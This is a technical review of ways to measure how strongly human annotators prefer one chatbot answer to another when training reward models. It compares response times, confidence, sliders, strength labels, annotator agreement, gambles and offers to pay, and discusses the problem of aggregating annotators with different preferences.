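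The table also shows that unreliable response times can reduce accuracy. On the drift-diffusion data, informative times improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, but shuffled times reduced it by 9.1 points. Pooling fast and slow annotators was almost as harmful. A developer who is unsure whether response times are informative therefore risks losing more accuracy than she could gain, at least with rankings as long as these. Kaufmann and colleagues found in other experiments that rankings of only two comparisons are less sensitive to noise.

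### Real annotation times

Kaufmann and colleagues then used the recorded times in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged four times, with 227 annotators in total. They drew one annotation per pair at random and trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They ranked the comparisons in groups of two, and grouped only comparisons from the same annotator with a similar length of text.

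They tested the reward models on held-out MultiPref comparisons and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts. As a control, they trained a version of ResponseRank that ranked the comparisons in random order. The results are averages over 30 runs.

| Training | MultiPref accuracy | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, three passes through the data | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Choices only, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1% |
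| ResponseRank with real times | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank with random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |

Real response times worked no better than random order on either test. On RewardBench 2, using them made the reward model about 5 points worse than ignoring them. On MultiPref, both real times and random order beat three passes of standard training, so the benefit came from the form of the loss, which seems to reduce overfitting. Stopping standard training after two passes worked better than either.

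The method beat standard training on this dataset when the researchers replaced the response times with the agreement between annotators, so the problem seems to lie in the times. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, besides choosing an answer, MultiPref annotators said how strong their preference was, judged which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave reasons. The recorded time covers all of this, so the few seconds an annotator spent choosing may be a small part of it.

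This could easily hide a strong relationship. Suppose decision time has a correlation of −0.5 with preference strength but accounts for only 3% of the variance in total time, and the rest of the variance is unrelated to preference strength. The correlation between total time and preference strength would then be about −0.09.

For a typical annotator in MultiPref, the correlation between total time and agreement was −0.08. Guessing that the quicker of two comparisons by the same annotator had more agreement would be right about 53% of the time. Even this weak relationship was partly due to text length, because annotators took longer over longer texts (a correlation of 0.47) and agreed slightly less about them. Among texts of similar length, the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.05.

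The explanation is plausible, but these numbers do not establish it. Annotators may have spent most of their time reading, taken breaks, or skimmed the answers and clicked. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of an individual's preference strength, because four people can agree on an answer that each of them only slightly prefers.

### How to test the explanation

A first check could use existing data. MultiPref includes the annotators' reasons and extra ratings, so a researcher could compare times only between annotations that required a similar amount of extra work. If the extra tasks weaken the relationship between time and agreement, that relationship should be stronger in these comparisons.

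A better test would record when the annotator chooses as well as when she finishes. The interface would show both answers, ask for a choice, and only then reveal the other questions. The researcher could then train one reward model on the time until the choice and another on the total time, using the same annotators, texts and choices. If the first model beats both random order and standard training while the second does not, the extra tasks explain the failure.

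If both fail, the next thing to check is reading time, which may be the cause. The researcher could start timing only after the annotator has finished reading, or use images, which people take in faster than text. She should also have annotators repeat some comparisons on another day, to measure each person's preference strength without relying on agreement with others.

Such a test should keep standard training as a baseline and choose the number of training passes separately for each method, because stopping one pass earlier changed MultiPref accuracy by more than using response times did. It should also record who gave each answer, so that ResponseRank can compare each annotator's response times only with that annotator's other times, whereas later work by Echenique and colleagues addresses anonymous annotators with different preferences.

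## Can response times recover the average preference of anonymous annotators?

Unlike choices alone, response times can in theory reveal what annotators prefer on average, even if each annotator answers a single question and nobody records who they are. But the method has to assume that all annotators are equally cautious and equally noisy, and if they are not, adding response times can make the result worse.

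### How a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

Suppose many annotators each compare answers A and B once. Of these, 80% prefer A by 0.5 in utility and 20% prefer B by 3. The average utility difference is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 3 = -0.2$, so B is better on average. If everyone decides by drift diffusion with a boundary of 1, about 73% of the majority pick A and almost none of the minority do. A therefore wins 58.5% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices scores A above B.

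*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which greatly harms the few who need them.

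With more than two answers, the pooled model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how this ranking can favour an answer that nobody likes much. The table gives the utilities of three summaries to three equal-sized groups of annotators.

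| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

At a temperature of 1, the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so it ranks first despite having the lowest average utility. The ranking can also depend on which comparisons the developer collects. In another example, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers ranks higher.

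Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling preserves the ranking if people's disagreements about each answer are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. But no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. They also warn against assuming that average utility is always the better target, since it gives people with the most extreme preferences great influence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) leaves open whether developers should aim for an average, a separate reward for each group or person, or some more robust compromise.

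### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst case. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and let a person choose A over B with log-odds of $\beta$ times the utility difference. If each person makes one comparison, then for any method there are populations where the best achievable average utility is about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

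times what the method achieves. At $\beta = 10$ this is a factor of 5.

Their proof uses one special answer among many. In a version with $\beta = 10$, 4.8% of people give the special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 95.2% give it 0 and all the others 0.01. The special answer's average utility is 0.048 and every other answer's is 0.0095, but votes split exactly evenly between any two answers. So even with unlimited choices, the observer can only guess which answer is special.

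Decision times would distinguish the people who love the special answer from everyone else. In a drift-diffusion model, $\beta = 10$ corresponds to a boundary of 5. When the special answer is one of the two options, the people who love it take about 5 seconds on average, and everyone else takes about 25.

The usual training method can lose more than a factor of 5. Gölz and colleagues show that its loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when training must keep the language model close to its original version. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers win at least half of comparisons against any permitted rival, never loses more than the factor in the formula.

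Developers could also record which comparisons come from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same annotator to correct the training objective, though the correction is approximate.

### Turning each response time into a weight

Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time, as several earlier methods do, doesn't recover the average preference. In the first example, the majority take 0.92 seconds on average and the minority take 0.33. The ratio is 0.21 in favour of A, but the true average is 0.2 in favour of B. Slow people contribute more to the mean time, so the ratio gives the most weight to people with the weakest preferences.

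In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique and colleagues instead give each response a weight that depends on its response time $t$. With $c$ again 1 for a choice of A and −1 for a choice of B, they look for a function $w(t)$ such that each person's average of $c\,w(t)$ is exactly their utility difference $\Delta u$, whatever its value. The average over a crowd is then the crowd's average utility difference, even if we don't know who gave each answer.

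For a given person, choice and decision time are independent, and the mean choice is $\tanh(a\,\Delta u)$. The weights must therefore average $\Delta u/\tanh(a\,\Delta u)$. Exactly one smooth function does this for every $\Delta u$:

$$w(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(c_k^2/t - 1\right)e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(-1)^k c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)\,a.$$

For quick decisions this is very close to $a/t - 1/a$. With a boundary of 1, the weights are:

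| Decision time (seconds) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the example, the majority's answers average 0.5 and the minority's average −3, so the overall average is −0.2, which is the correct value. But individual answers are very noisy. Even an observer who knows the boundary needs about 560 answers before an average of −0.2 is two standard errors from zero.

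If an annotator is interrupted during a comparison, the estimate barely suffers, because her slow answer gets almost no weight. Careless fast clicks can distort it a lot, because someone who picks at random after 0.05 seconds gets a weight of 19, as much as 19 people who each take half a second.

### Finding the boundary from the fastest answers

The weights depend on the boundary, which the observer has to estimate from the same data. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers, because preferences hardly affect them. Over such short times, noise moves the evidence far more than the drift does, so how often the evidence reaches the boundary very early depends mostly on how far away the boundary is.

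For $n$ answers with times $t_i$, they calculate

$$\hat L(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lambda t_i}, \qquad \hat a = \frac{\log \hat L(\lambda) - \log \hat L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}.$$

A large $\lambda$ makes all but the quickest answers negligible. The method uses a $\lambda$ that grows slowly with the amount of data, as $(\log n)^{3/2}$, which is about 28 for 10,000 answers. A simpler estimate, $-\log\hat L(\lambda)/\sqrt{2\lambda}$, also approaches the boundary eventually, but preferences distort it more. For the crowd in the example, ignoring sampling error, the simpler estimate would be 0.81 with 10,000 answers and the combined one 0.98, compared with a true boundary of 1.

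They prove that if all annotators share a boundary, the estimated average approaches the true one as the number of annotators grows, even if each gives only one answer. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, regressing $c\,w(t)$ on the feature differences recovers the average weights. The worst-case factor of 5 then disappears.

Reading time is a serious problem for this estimate. Leaving an extra 0.1 seconds in every response time raises the estimated boundary in the example from 0.98 to 2.1. Echenique and colleagues give a version that also estimates the non-decision time, but it requires this time to be the same for every answer, which is unlikely when annotators read long texts at different speeds.

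### Simulations and a small real gain

In simulations with a boundary of 1.25 and up to ten million answers, the new method's error kept shrinking as the data grew. A Bradley–Terry model's error levelled off, even though the researchers had given the model the true boundary. In one case, individual utility differences were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75. The true average is 0.25, but choices alone give an estimate of about 0.22, however many people answer.

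For the test with real people, Echenique and colleagues reused the delayed-payment experiment from their earlier work, with 13,793 choices by 98 participants. They drew choices at random, ignored who had made them, and estimated the average weights on money and delay. They then compared the direction of the weights with a target, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. With 5,000 choices, the new method reached about 0.998. Estimates from choices alone levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994.

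That is a small gain. Both estimates are close to the true direction, with errors of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. If the two true weights were equal, these errors would make the estimated ratio between them wrong by about 14% and 26%. The gain could therefore matter to someone setting a price on delay, but it would rarely change which option looks better on average.

The target is also open to question. To create it, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and averaged the results. Each participant's fitted weights depend on her caution and noise as well as her preferences, so someone who chooses very consistently counts for more in the average. Matching the target shows that response times helped to recover an average of individual choice models, which is the true average utility only if everyone has the same caution and noise.

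### Predicting a new group's choices

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* tries to predict the choices of each kind of person separately. Its impossibility theorem, described in the previous section, applies to a one-layer network given only choices, and the impossibility no longer holds when response times are added.

However, the method needs several annotators with the same preferences to answer each question so that it can calculate the ratio of mean choice to mean time. Its error shrinks to zero only as both the number of such annotators and the number of examples grow. It therefore doesn't help with anonymous annotators, because someone must already know which of them share preferences.

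The table shows how often two networks predicted simulated choices correctly. The theorem does not cover GPT-2, an early language model with many layers.

| Network | Familiar groups, choices only | Familiar groups, with times | New group, choices only | New group, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved predictions for new groups but made those for familiar groups slightly worse. Adding layers did not remove the difficulty in this experiment. In a test on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, GPT-2 was given 16 examples from a new group and then predicted 70.5% of choices correctly with response times and 63.1% without. With four examples, it predicted 60.5% correctly with response times and 58.1% without.

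### If some annotators are more cautious

The method for anonymous crowds assumes that everyone has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries differ, the estimated boundary approaches the lowest one in the crowd. The method then treats careful people as hasty people with weak preferences.

Suppose half the annotators have a boundary of 1 and prefer A by 1, while the other half are more cautious, with a boundary of 2, and prefer B by 2. The true average preference is 0.5 in favour of B. The cautious half take about 1 second per decision and the others about 0.76. The method uses the weights for a boundary of 1, which are tiny after a second, so the cautious annotators' preference of 2 counts as only about 0.41. The estimated average is therefore 0.29 in favour of A.

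Choices alone would have given the right answer, because B wins 56% of the comparisons. The cautious annotators almost always choose B, but using response times discards this information.

The error is small if the annotators' boundaries are similar. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as the users of a particular annotation interface. A developer could also ask each annotator enough questions to estimate each one's boundary, but then the data would no longer be anonymous.

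### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Measuring everyone's caution still wouldn't make their utilities comparable, because we can infer a person's utility differences from decision times only in units of her own noise. Suppose a wine expert and a novice would get equal pleasure from a better bottle, but the expert's judgements are half as noisy. If both set their decision boundaries in proportion to their noise, the method gives the expert's preference twice as much weight.

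D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show how much depends on a common unit. They consider a planner who ranks social outcomes using everyone's utilities and accepts three conditions:

- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- It makes no difference which person has which utilities.

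Suppose the planner can compare gains and losses between people but not how well off they are. The planner's ranking must then stay the same when a different constant is added to each person's utilities, or when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that such a planner must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities, which is the same as ranking them by the average if the population is fixed.

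If each person's utilities can have their own unit, the only rules that satisfy the first two conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. This is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, and it applies even when each person's utilities are cardinal.

Response times alone do not get around Arrow's theorem, because they measure each person's utility differences only in that person's own unit, and the theorem still applies in that case. Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way around the theorem because they measure the intensity of preferences, but the common unit comes from the assumption of equal noise. In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin calls it "somewhat arbitrary" to assume that gains are comparable across people but levels are not, and he derives a similar result when both are comparable. Response times give no information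 about utility levels, so they could not support a rule that puts the worst-off person first.

The assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy has a precedent in economics. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest improvement a person can notice should count equally for everyone. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) defends this rule with the example of two colleagues, one who uses a wheelchair and one who walks easily, who both want the parking space next to their office. A little extra distance makes a large difference to the wheelchair user but is hardly noticeable to the other colleague, so the rule gives the space to the wheelchair user.

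The example is persuasive because the person who notices more also seems to suffer more, whereas the wine expert is only more skilled at noticing. Annotators differ both in how much they notice and in how much it affects them, so a developer who assumes equal noise is deciding how much each person's preferences should count.

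## Do confidence, ratings or agreement measure preference strength better?

A developer who wants to know how strongly an annotator prefers an answer can ask her, compare her with other annotators, or offer her a gamble. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* argues for using response times partly because they require no extra effort from the annotator, while ratings, labels and sliders complicate the interface and make her think harder. The alternatives therefore have to be more informative to be worth using. So far, agreement among annotators and offers to pay have improved learned models more than response times have, but neither measures only preference strength.

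### Confidence

Stated confidence is a person's report of how sure she is that she chose the better option. In 2013, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found that people choosing between snacks were more confident when the snacks differed more in value to them. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* reports the same pattern for 31 hungry participants, with value measured by how much money they had bid for each snack before choosing. A participant buys the snack at a random price if she bid at least that much, so her best bid is exactly what the snack is worth to her. The bids therefore measure value independently of the choices. Participants were also less confident when they took longer to choose or looked back and forth between the snacks more often.

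Confidence also helps predict which choices will last. Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, found that people were more likely to change their minds about choices they had made with low confidence. This was clearest in people whose confidence reports were most accurate. Confident choices were also more consistent, in that people less often preferred A to B and B to C but C to A.

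But a person can be sure of a preference that hardly matters to her. In Tversky's example, she would be certain that a trip to Paris plus a dollar is better than the trip alone. Suppose a person's beliefs about a utility difference follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Her confidence that the first option is better is $\Phi(\mu/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ and $s$ are both 2, she is 84% sure. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.25, she is 98% sure, although the preference is a quarter as strong.

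People differ in how well they know what each option is worth to them. In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, Lee and Coricelli (2020) found that this certainty affects confidence, consistency and response time, in addition to the effect of the difference in value between the options. Confidence also depends on how good the chosen option is, according to *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning*. Confidence, like speed, could therefore make a preference between two excellent answers seem stronger than an equal preference between two poor ones.

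Even perfectly accurate confidence would become uninformative for strong preferences, because few people could report the difference between 98.2% and 99.97%. Choice frequencies have the same limitation, but a single confidence report could replace many repeated choices.

### Confidence combined with time or gaze

Confidence and decision time could be more useful together. In the earlier example from Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki's model, a person who starts out not knowing how large the utility difference is estimates it at $E/(1+t)$ after $t$ seconds with total evidence $E$. Her confidence is then

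$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{E}{\sqrt{1+t}}\right).$$

If one person stops after half a second with total evidence of 1, and another stops after five seconds with total evidence of 2, both are 79% confident. But the first estimates the difference at 0.67 and the second at 0.33. An observer who knew only their confidence would think their preferences were equally strong. Knowing the times too, the observer could work out both estimates and see that the second person demanded more evidence.

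This calculation assumes that people know how noisy their own judgements are, but they may not. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* combines confidence reports with gaze recordings. When people's sense of the options' values was less precise, their choices became less consistent, but their confidence did not fall. Their confidence depended on how much attention they had paid to the options and on noise in the later comparison. These studies used gaze to explain confidence, but did not use the two together to learn a reward function.

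### Sliders

A slider lets a person show the direction and strength of a preference in one answer. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people compare two robot trajectories, $P$ and $Q$, on a slider from −1 (strongly prefer $Q$) to 1 (strongly prefer $P$). Apart from random error, they assume that the slider's position is

$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta},$$

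cut off at −1 and 1. Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that the person already considers a strong preference. If $\delta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, a difference of 3.5 puts the slider halfway to the end, and any difference of 7 or more puts it at the end.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an error-free choice shows only that the chosen option's weighted sum is larger than the other's. An error-free slider answer gives an equation for the weights, unless the slider is at the end of its range. But the observer doesn't know $\alpha\delta$, which varies from person to person, so sliders, like decision times, measure each person's preferences in that person's own unit.

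In a simulated driving task with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared sliders with a three-way choice between one trajectory, the other, and "about equal". After 20 well-chosen questions, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with the three-way choice.

Real users were less precise than the simulated ones. Pilot tests suggested that their random errors had a standard deviation of 0.35, about a third of the distance from the middle of the slider to the end, compared with 0.1 in the simulation. In two studies with 18 and 14 participants, a robot learned how each person wanted it to serve a drink. After ten questions, rewards learned from sliders predicted further slider answers significantly better than rewards learned from three-answer questions. However, participants did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher with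 sliders, and they found the three-answer question slightly easier.

### From "slightly better" to a number

Annotators of chatbot answers more often choose a phrase, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and the developer has to turn it into a number $m$. Meta used this number as a margin when it trained Llama 2:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\right)\right)}.$$

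With a margin of 3, the reward model must score the chosen answer 3 points higher to give the annotator's choice a probability of 50%, so training pushes the scores further apart. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains shrank with scale, and strength labels never became standard practice.

A developer can instead multiply the ordinary loss by $m$, so that strong preferences count for more. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) evaluated both methods in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using about 6,800 comparisons and setting $m$ to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The table shows scores on RewardBench, an older test of reward models. In the last column, the model had first learned to predict separate helpfulness ratings of each answer.

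| Use of the strength label | Comparisons only | Ratings, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| As a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| As a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting raised the score by about a point in both cases. Ratings alone scored 93.0, so combining the two kinds of feedback worked best. These gains are promising but uncertain, because the test has only about 3,000 questions and each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point.

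The labels work like extra votes when they are used as weights. Suppose 60% of annotators call answer A slightly better and 40% call answer B much better. If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", B wins by 1.2 to 0.6, and training converges to a reward difference of $\log 2 = 0.69$ in favour of B. If it counts only 1.4 times as much, A wins by 0.6 to 0.56. The annotators' answers are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on the number the developer chooses. Developers choose very different numbers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10, following earlier work that gave these values to the same three phrases.

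Annotators also use the phrases differently. The raw labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.489 for direction and strength together, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs with wide disagreement or no overall winner. This filtering removes careless labels, but also pairs on which people really disagree.

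A later dataset of about 40,000 pairs suggests that training or working culture can affect the labels too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one company to recruit annotators for English-language and coding tasks and another for other languages. The first company's labels clustered around "better", while the second's clustered around no difference. The first company may have taught its annotators to give firmer judgements, but the second company's tasks may also have been easier, with smaller differences between answers.

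In MultiPref, the dataset on which response times failed, annotators marked each preference as slight or clear. When Kaufmann and colleagues used these labels in ResponseRank, their method for ranking comparisons by strength, the RewardBench 2 score was 0.6 points higher than with standard training, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.414). With only two labels, many comparisons share a label, and the method cannot rank those against each other.

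### Asking which preference is stronger

An annotator could compare two preferences instead of giving numbers. If she prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers C to D, then $u_A - u_B > u_C - u_D$. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that, under reasonable assumptions, such comparisons determine utilities up to scale and an additive constant.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use the reward difference of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. They hold that margin fixed at each training step because the model could otherwise reduce its loss by reversing the weaker preference. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 judged which preference was stronger in pairs drawn from 5,000 comparisons. A separate reward model scored the resulting chatbot's answers higher than those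 of a chatbot trained without strength information in 62% of cases. The figure was 57% for a chatbot trained with margins from numerical scores.

The method did not help the chatbot predict which answer was better. Another version, which paired each preference with weaker ones, seemed to improve its accuracy by 8 percentage points. But accuracy did not fall when the researchers replaced the strength judgements with random ones, so the improvement probably came from how they selected the pairs. Language models produced all the labels in these experiments. It is still unclear whether people can reliably say if they care more about a better poem or a better recipe.

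### Agreement among annotators

Agreement gave the best result on MultiPref. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed, the RewardBench 2 score was 3.0 points higher than with standard training. The method matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needs four judgements instead of one, so it used about 2.8 times as many judgements in total. This raises the cost unless the developer was going to collect several judgements per pair anyway.

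Agreement also mixes how strongly each person feels with how much people differ. Suppose everyone in one crowd values A 1 unit more than B and makes Bradley–Terry errors, so each annotator picks A 73% of the time. In another crowd, 73% of people strongly prefer A, 27% strongly prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes. Four random annotators from either crowd all pick A a little over 28% of the time, and every other split also has the same probability in both crowds, so an observer can't tell mild preferences from strong but conflicting ones.

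Unanimous annotators may also each have only a slight preference, so the improvement on RewardBench 2 may have little to do with preference strength. If four people agree, a fifth would probably agree too, so the label is more reliable. Giving reliable labels more influence should help a reward model on questions with widely accepted answers, whether or not anyone feels strongly about them.

### Gambles

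Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method needs only choices between gambles, without response times or ratings. Suppose a diner prefers curry to soup and soup to salad. She can have soup for certain, or a gamble that gives her curry with probability $p$ and salad otherwise. If she is indifferent at $p = 0.9$, then

$$u_{\text{soup}} = 0.9\,u_{\text{curry}} + 0.1\,u_{\text{salad}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{u_{\text{soup}} - u_{\text{salad}}}{u_{\text{curry}} - u_{\text{soup}}} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9.$$

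Her preference for soup over salad is nine times as strong as her preference for curry over soup. If she makes no mistakes, five answers narrow the point of indifference to a range of about 3 percentage points, using Amin and Singh's method of halving the range with each answer.

The method assumes that she weights each outcome by its probability. If she treats a 90% chance as if it were 70%, her preference for soup over salad is only 2.3 times as strong as her preference for curry over soup. Someone who dislikes the suspense of gambling would also seem to value soup more than she does, because she would accept it just to avoid the gamble. If she weights outcomes by their probabilities, caution about risk is not a problem, because it is already part of her utilities. She turns down gambles because the step from salad to soup matters more to her than the step from soup to curry.

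Choosing a language model is like choosing a gamble, because each model does better on some prompts and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always choose the preferred model if its data show only which answer is better. Suppose one model corrects a medical error and another improves the style of a different answer. Two developers may agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which improvement matters more. They would supply the same data, so any training method would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the model they like less.

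### Offers to pay

Whitfill and Slocum suggest gambles for future work, but in their own study they asked people how much they would pay for the better of two answers. They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five annotators, who reported that naming an amount made each comparison take 6–10% longer. One annotator would pay about 49 times as much to get a list of data structures instead of an error message as to get a more formal definition of "nuclear family" instead of a chattier one.

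They tested the offers against 401 choices between whole models, in which annotators compared two simplified models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the offers for individual answers selected the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. This is unusually direct evidence, because the amounts offered helped to predict how people make trade-offs between prompts.

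The gains in ordinary training were smaller. The chatbot trained on offers gave the preferred answer in 51.6% of cases, compared with 51.1% for the one trained on choices. When the researchers weighted each case by the amount offered, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The chatbot trained on offers did worse on style, which is a sensible trade-off if people care less about style.

The annotators never had to pay, and people often name larger amounts when the money isn't real. This distorts the results if they exaggerate more for answers that seem important or virtuous, but not if they exaggerate every amount by the same factor. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to a person as the last. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's offers by their standard deviation to put everyone on one scale, which also removes any real difference between annotators in how much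 they care.

### How the signals compare

| Signal | Assumption needed | Main failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | People choose faster when they care more | Reading, caution and distraction also affect speed | Fewer wrong predictions about delayed payments, but no benefit on MultiPref |
| Stated confidence | People are surer when the utility difference is larger | People can be certain about trivial differences | Predicts changes of mind (Folke and colleagues) |
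| Slider | Position is proportional to the utility difference | People use different scales and place the slider imprecisely | Better predictions, but no clear improvement in the robot's behaviour (Wilde and colleagues) |
| Strength labels | Phrases mean the same to everyone and the developer picks the right numbers | The numbers are arbitrary | 0 to 1.2 points on RewardBench (Wang and colleagues); 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, not significant (Kaufmann and colleagues) |
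| Comparing two preferences | People can compare strengths across topics | The comparison may be too hard for people | Better chatbot answers with labels from language models (Chittepu and colleagues) |
| Agreement | Annotators have similar preferences | Conflicting strong preferences look like mild ones | 3.0 points on RewardBench 2 (Kaufmann and colleagues) |
| Gambles | People weight outcomes by their probabilities | Distorted probabilities or a dislike of gambling change the answer | Established theory, but not yet tested on chatbot answers |
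| Offers to pay | Each dollar is worth the same | People may exaggerate when they don't have to pay | Preferred model chosen in 90.3% of cases instead of 83.3% (Whitfill and Slocum) |
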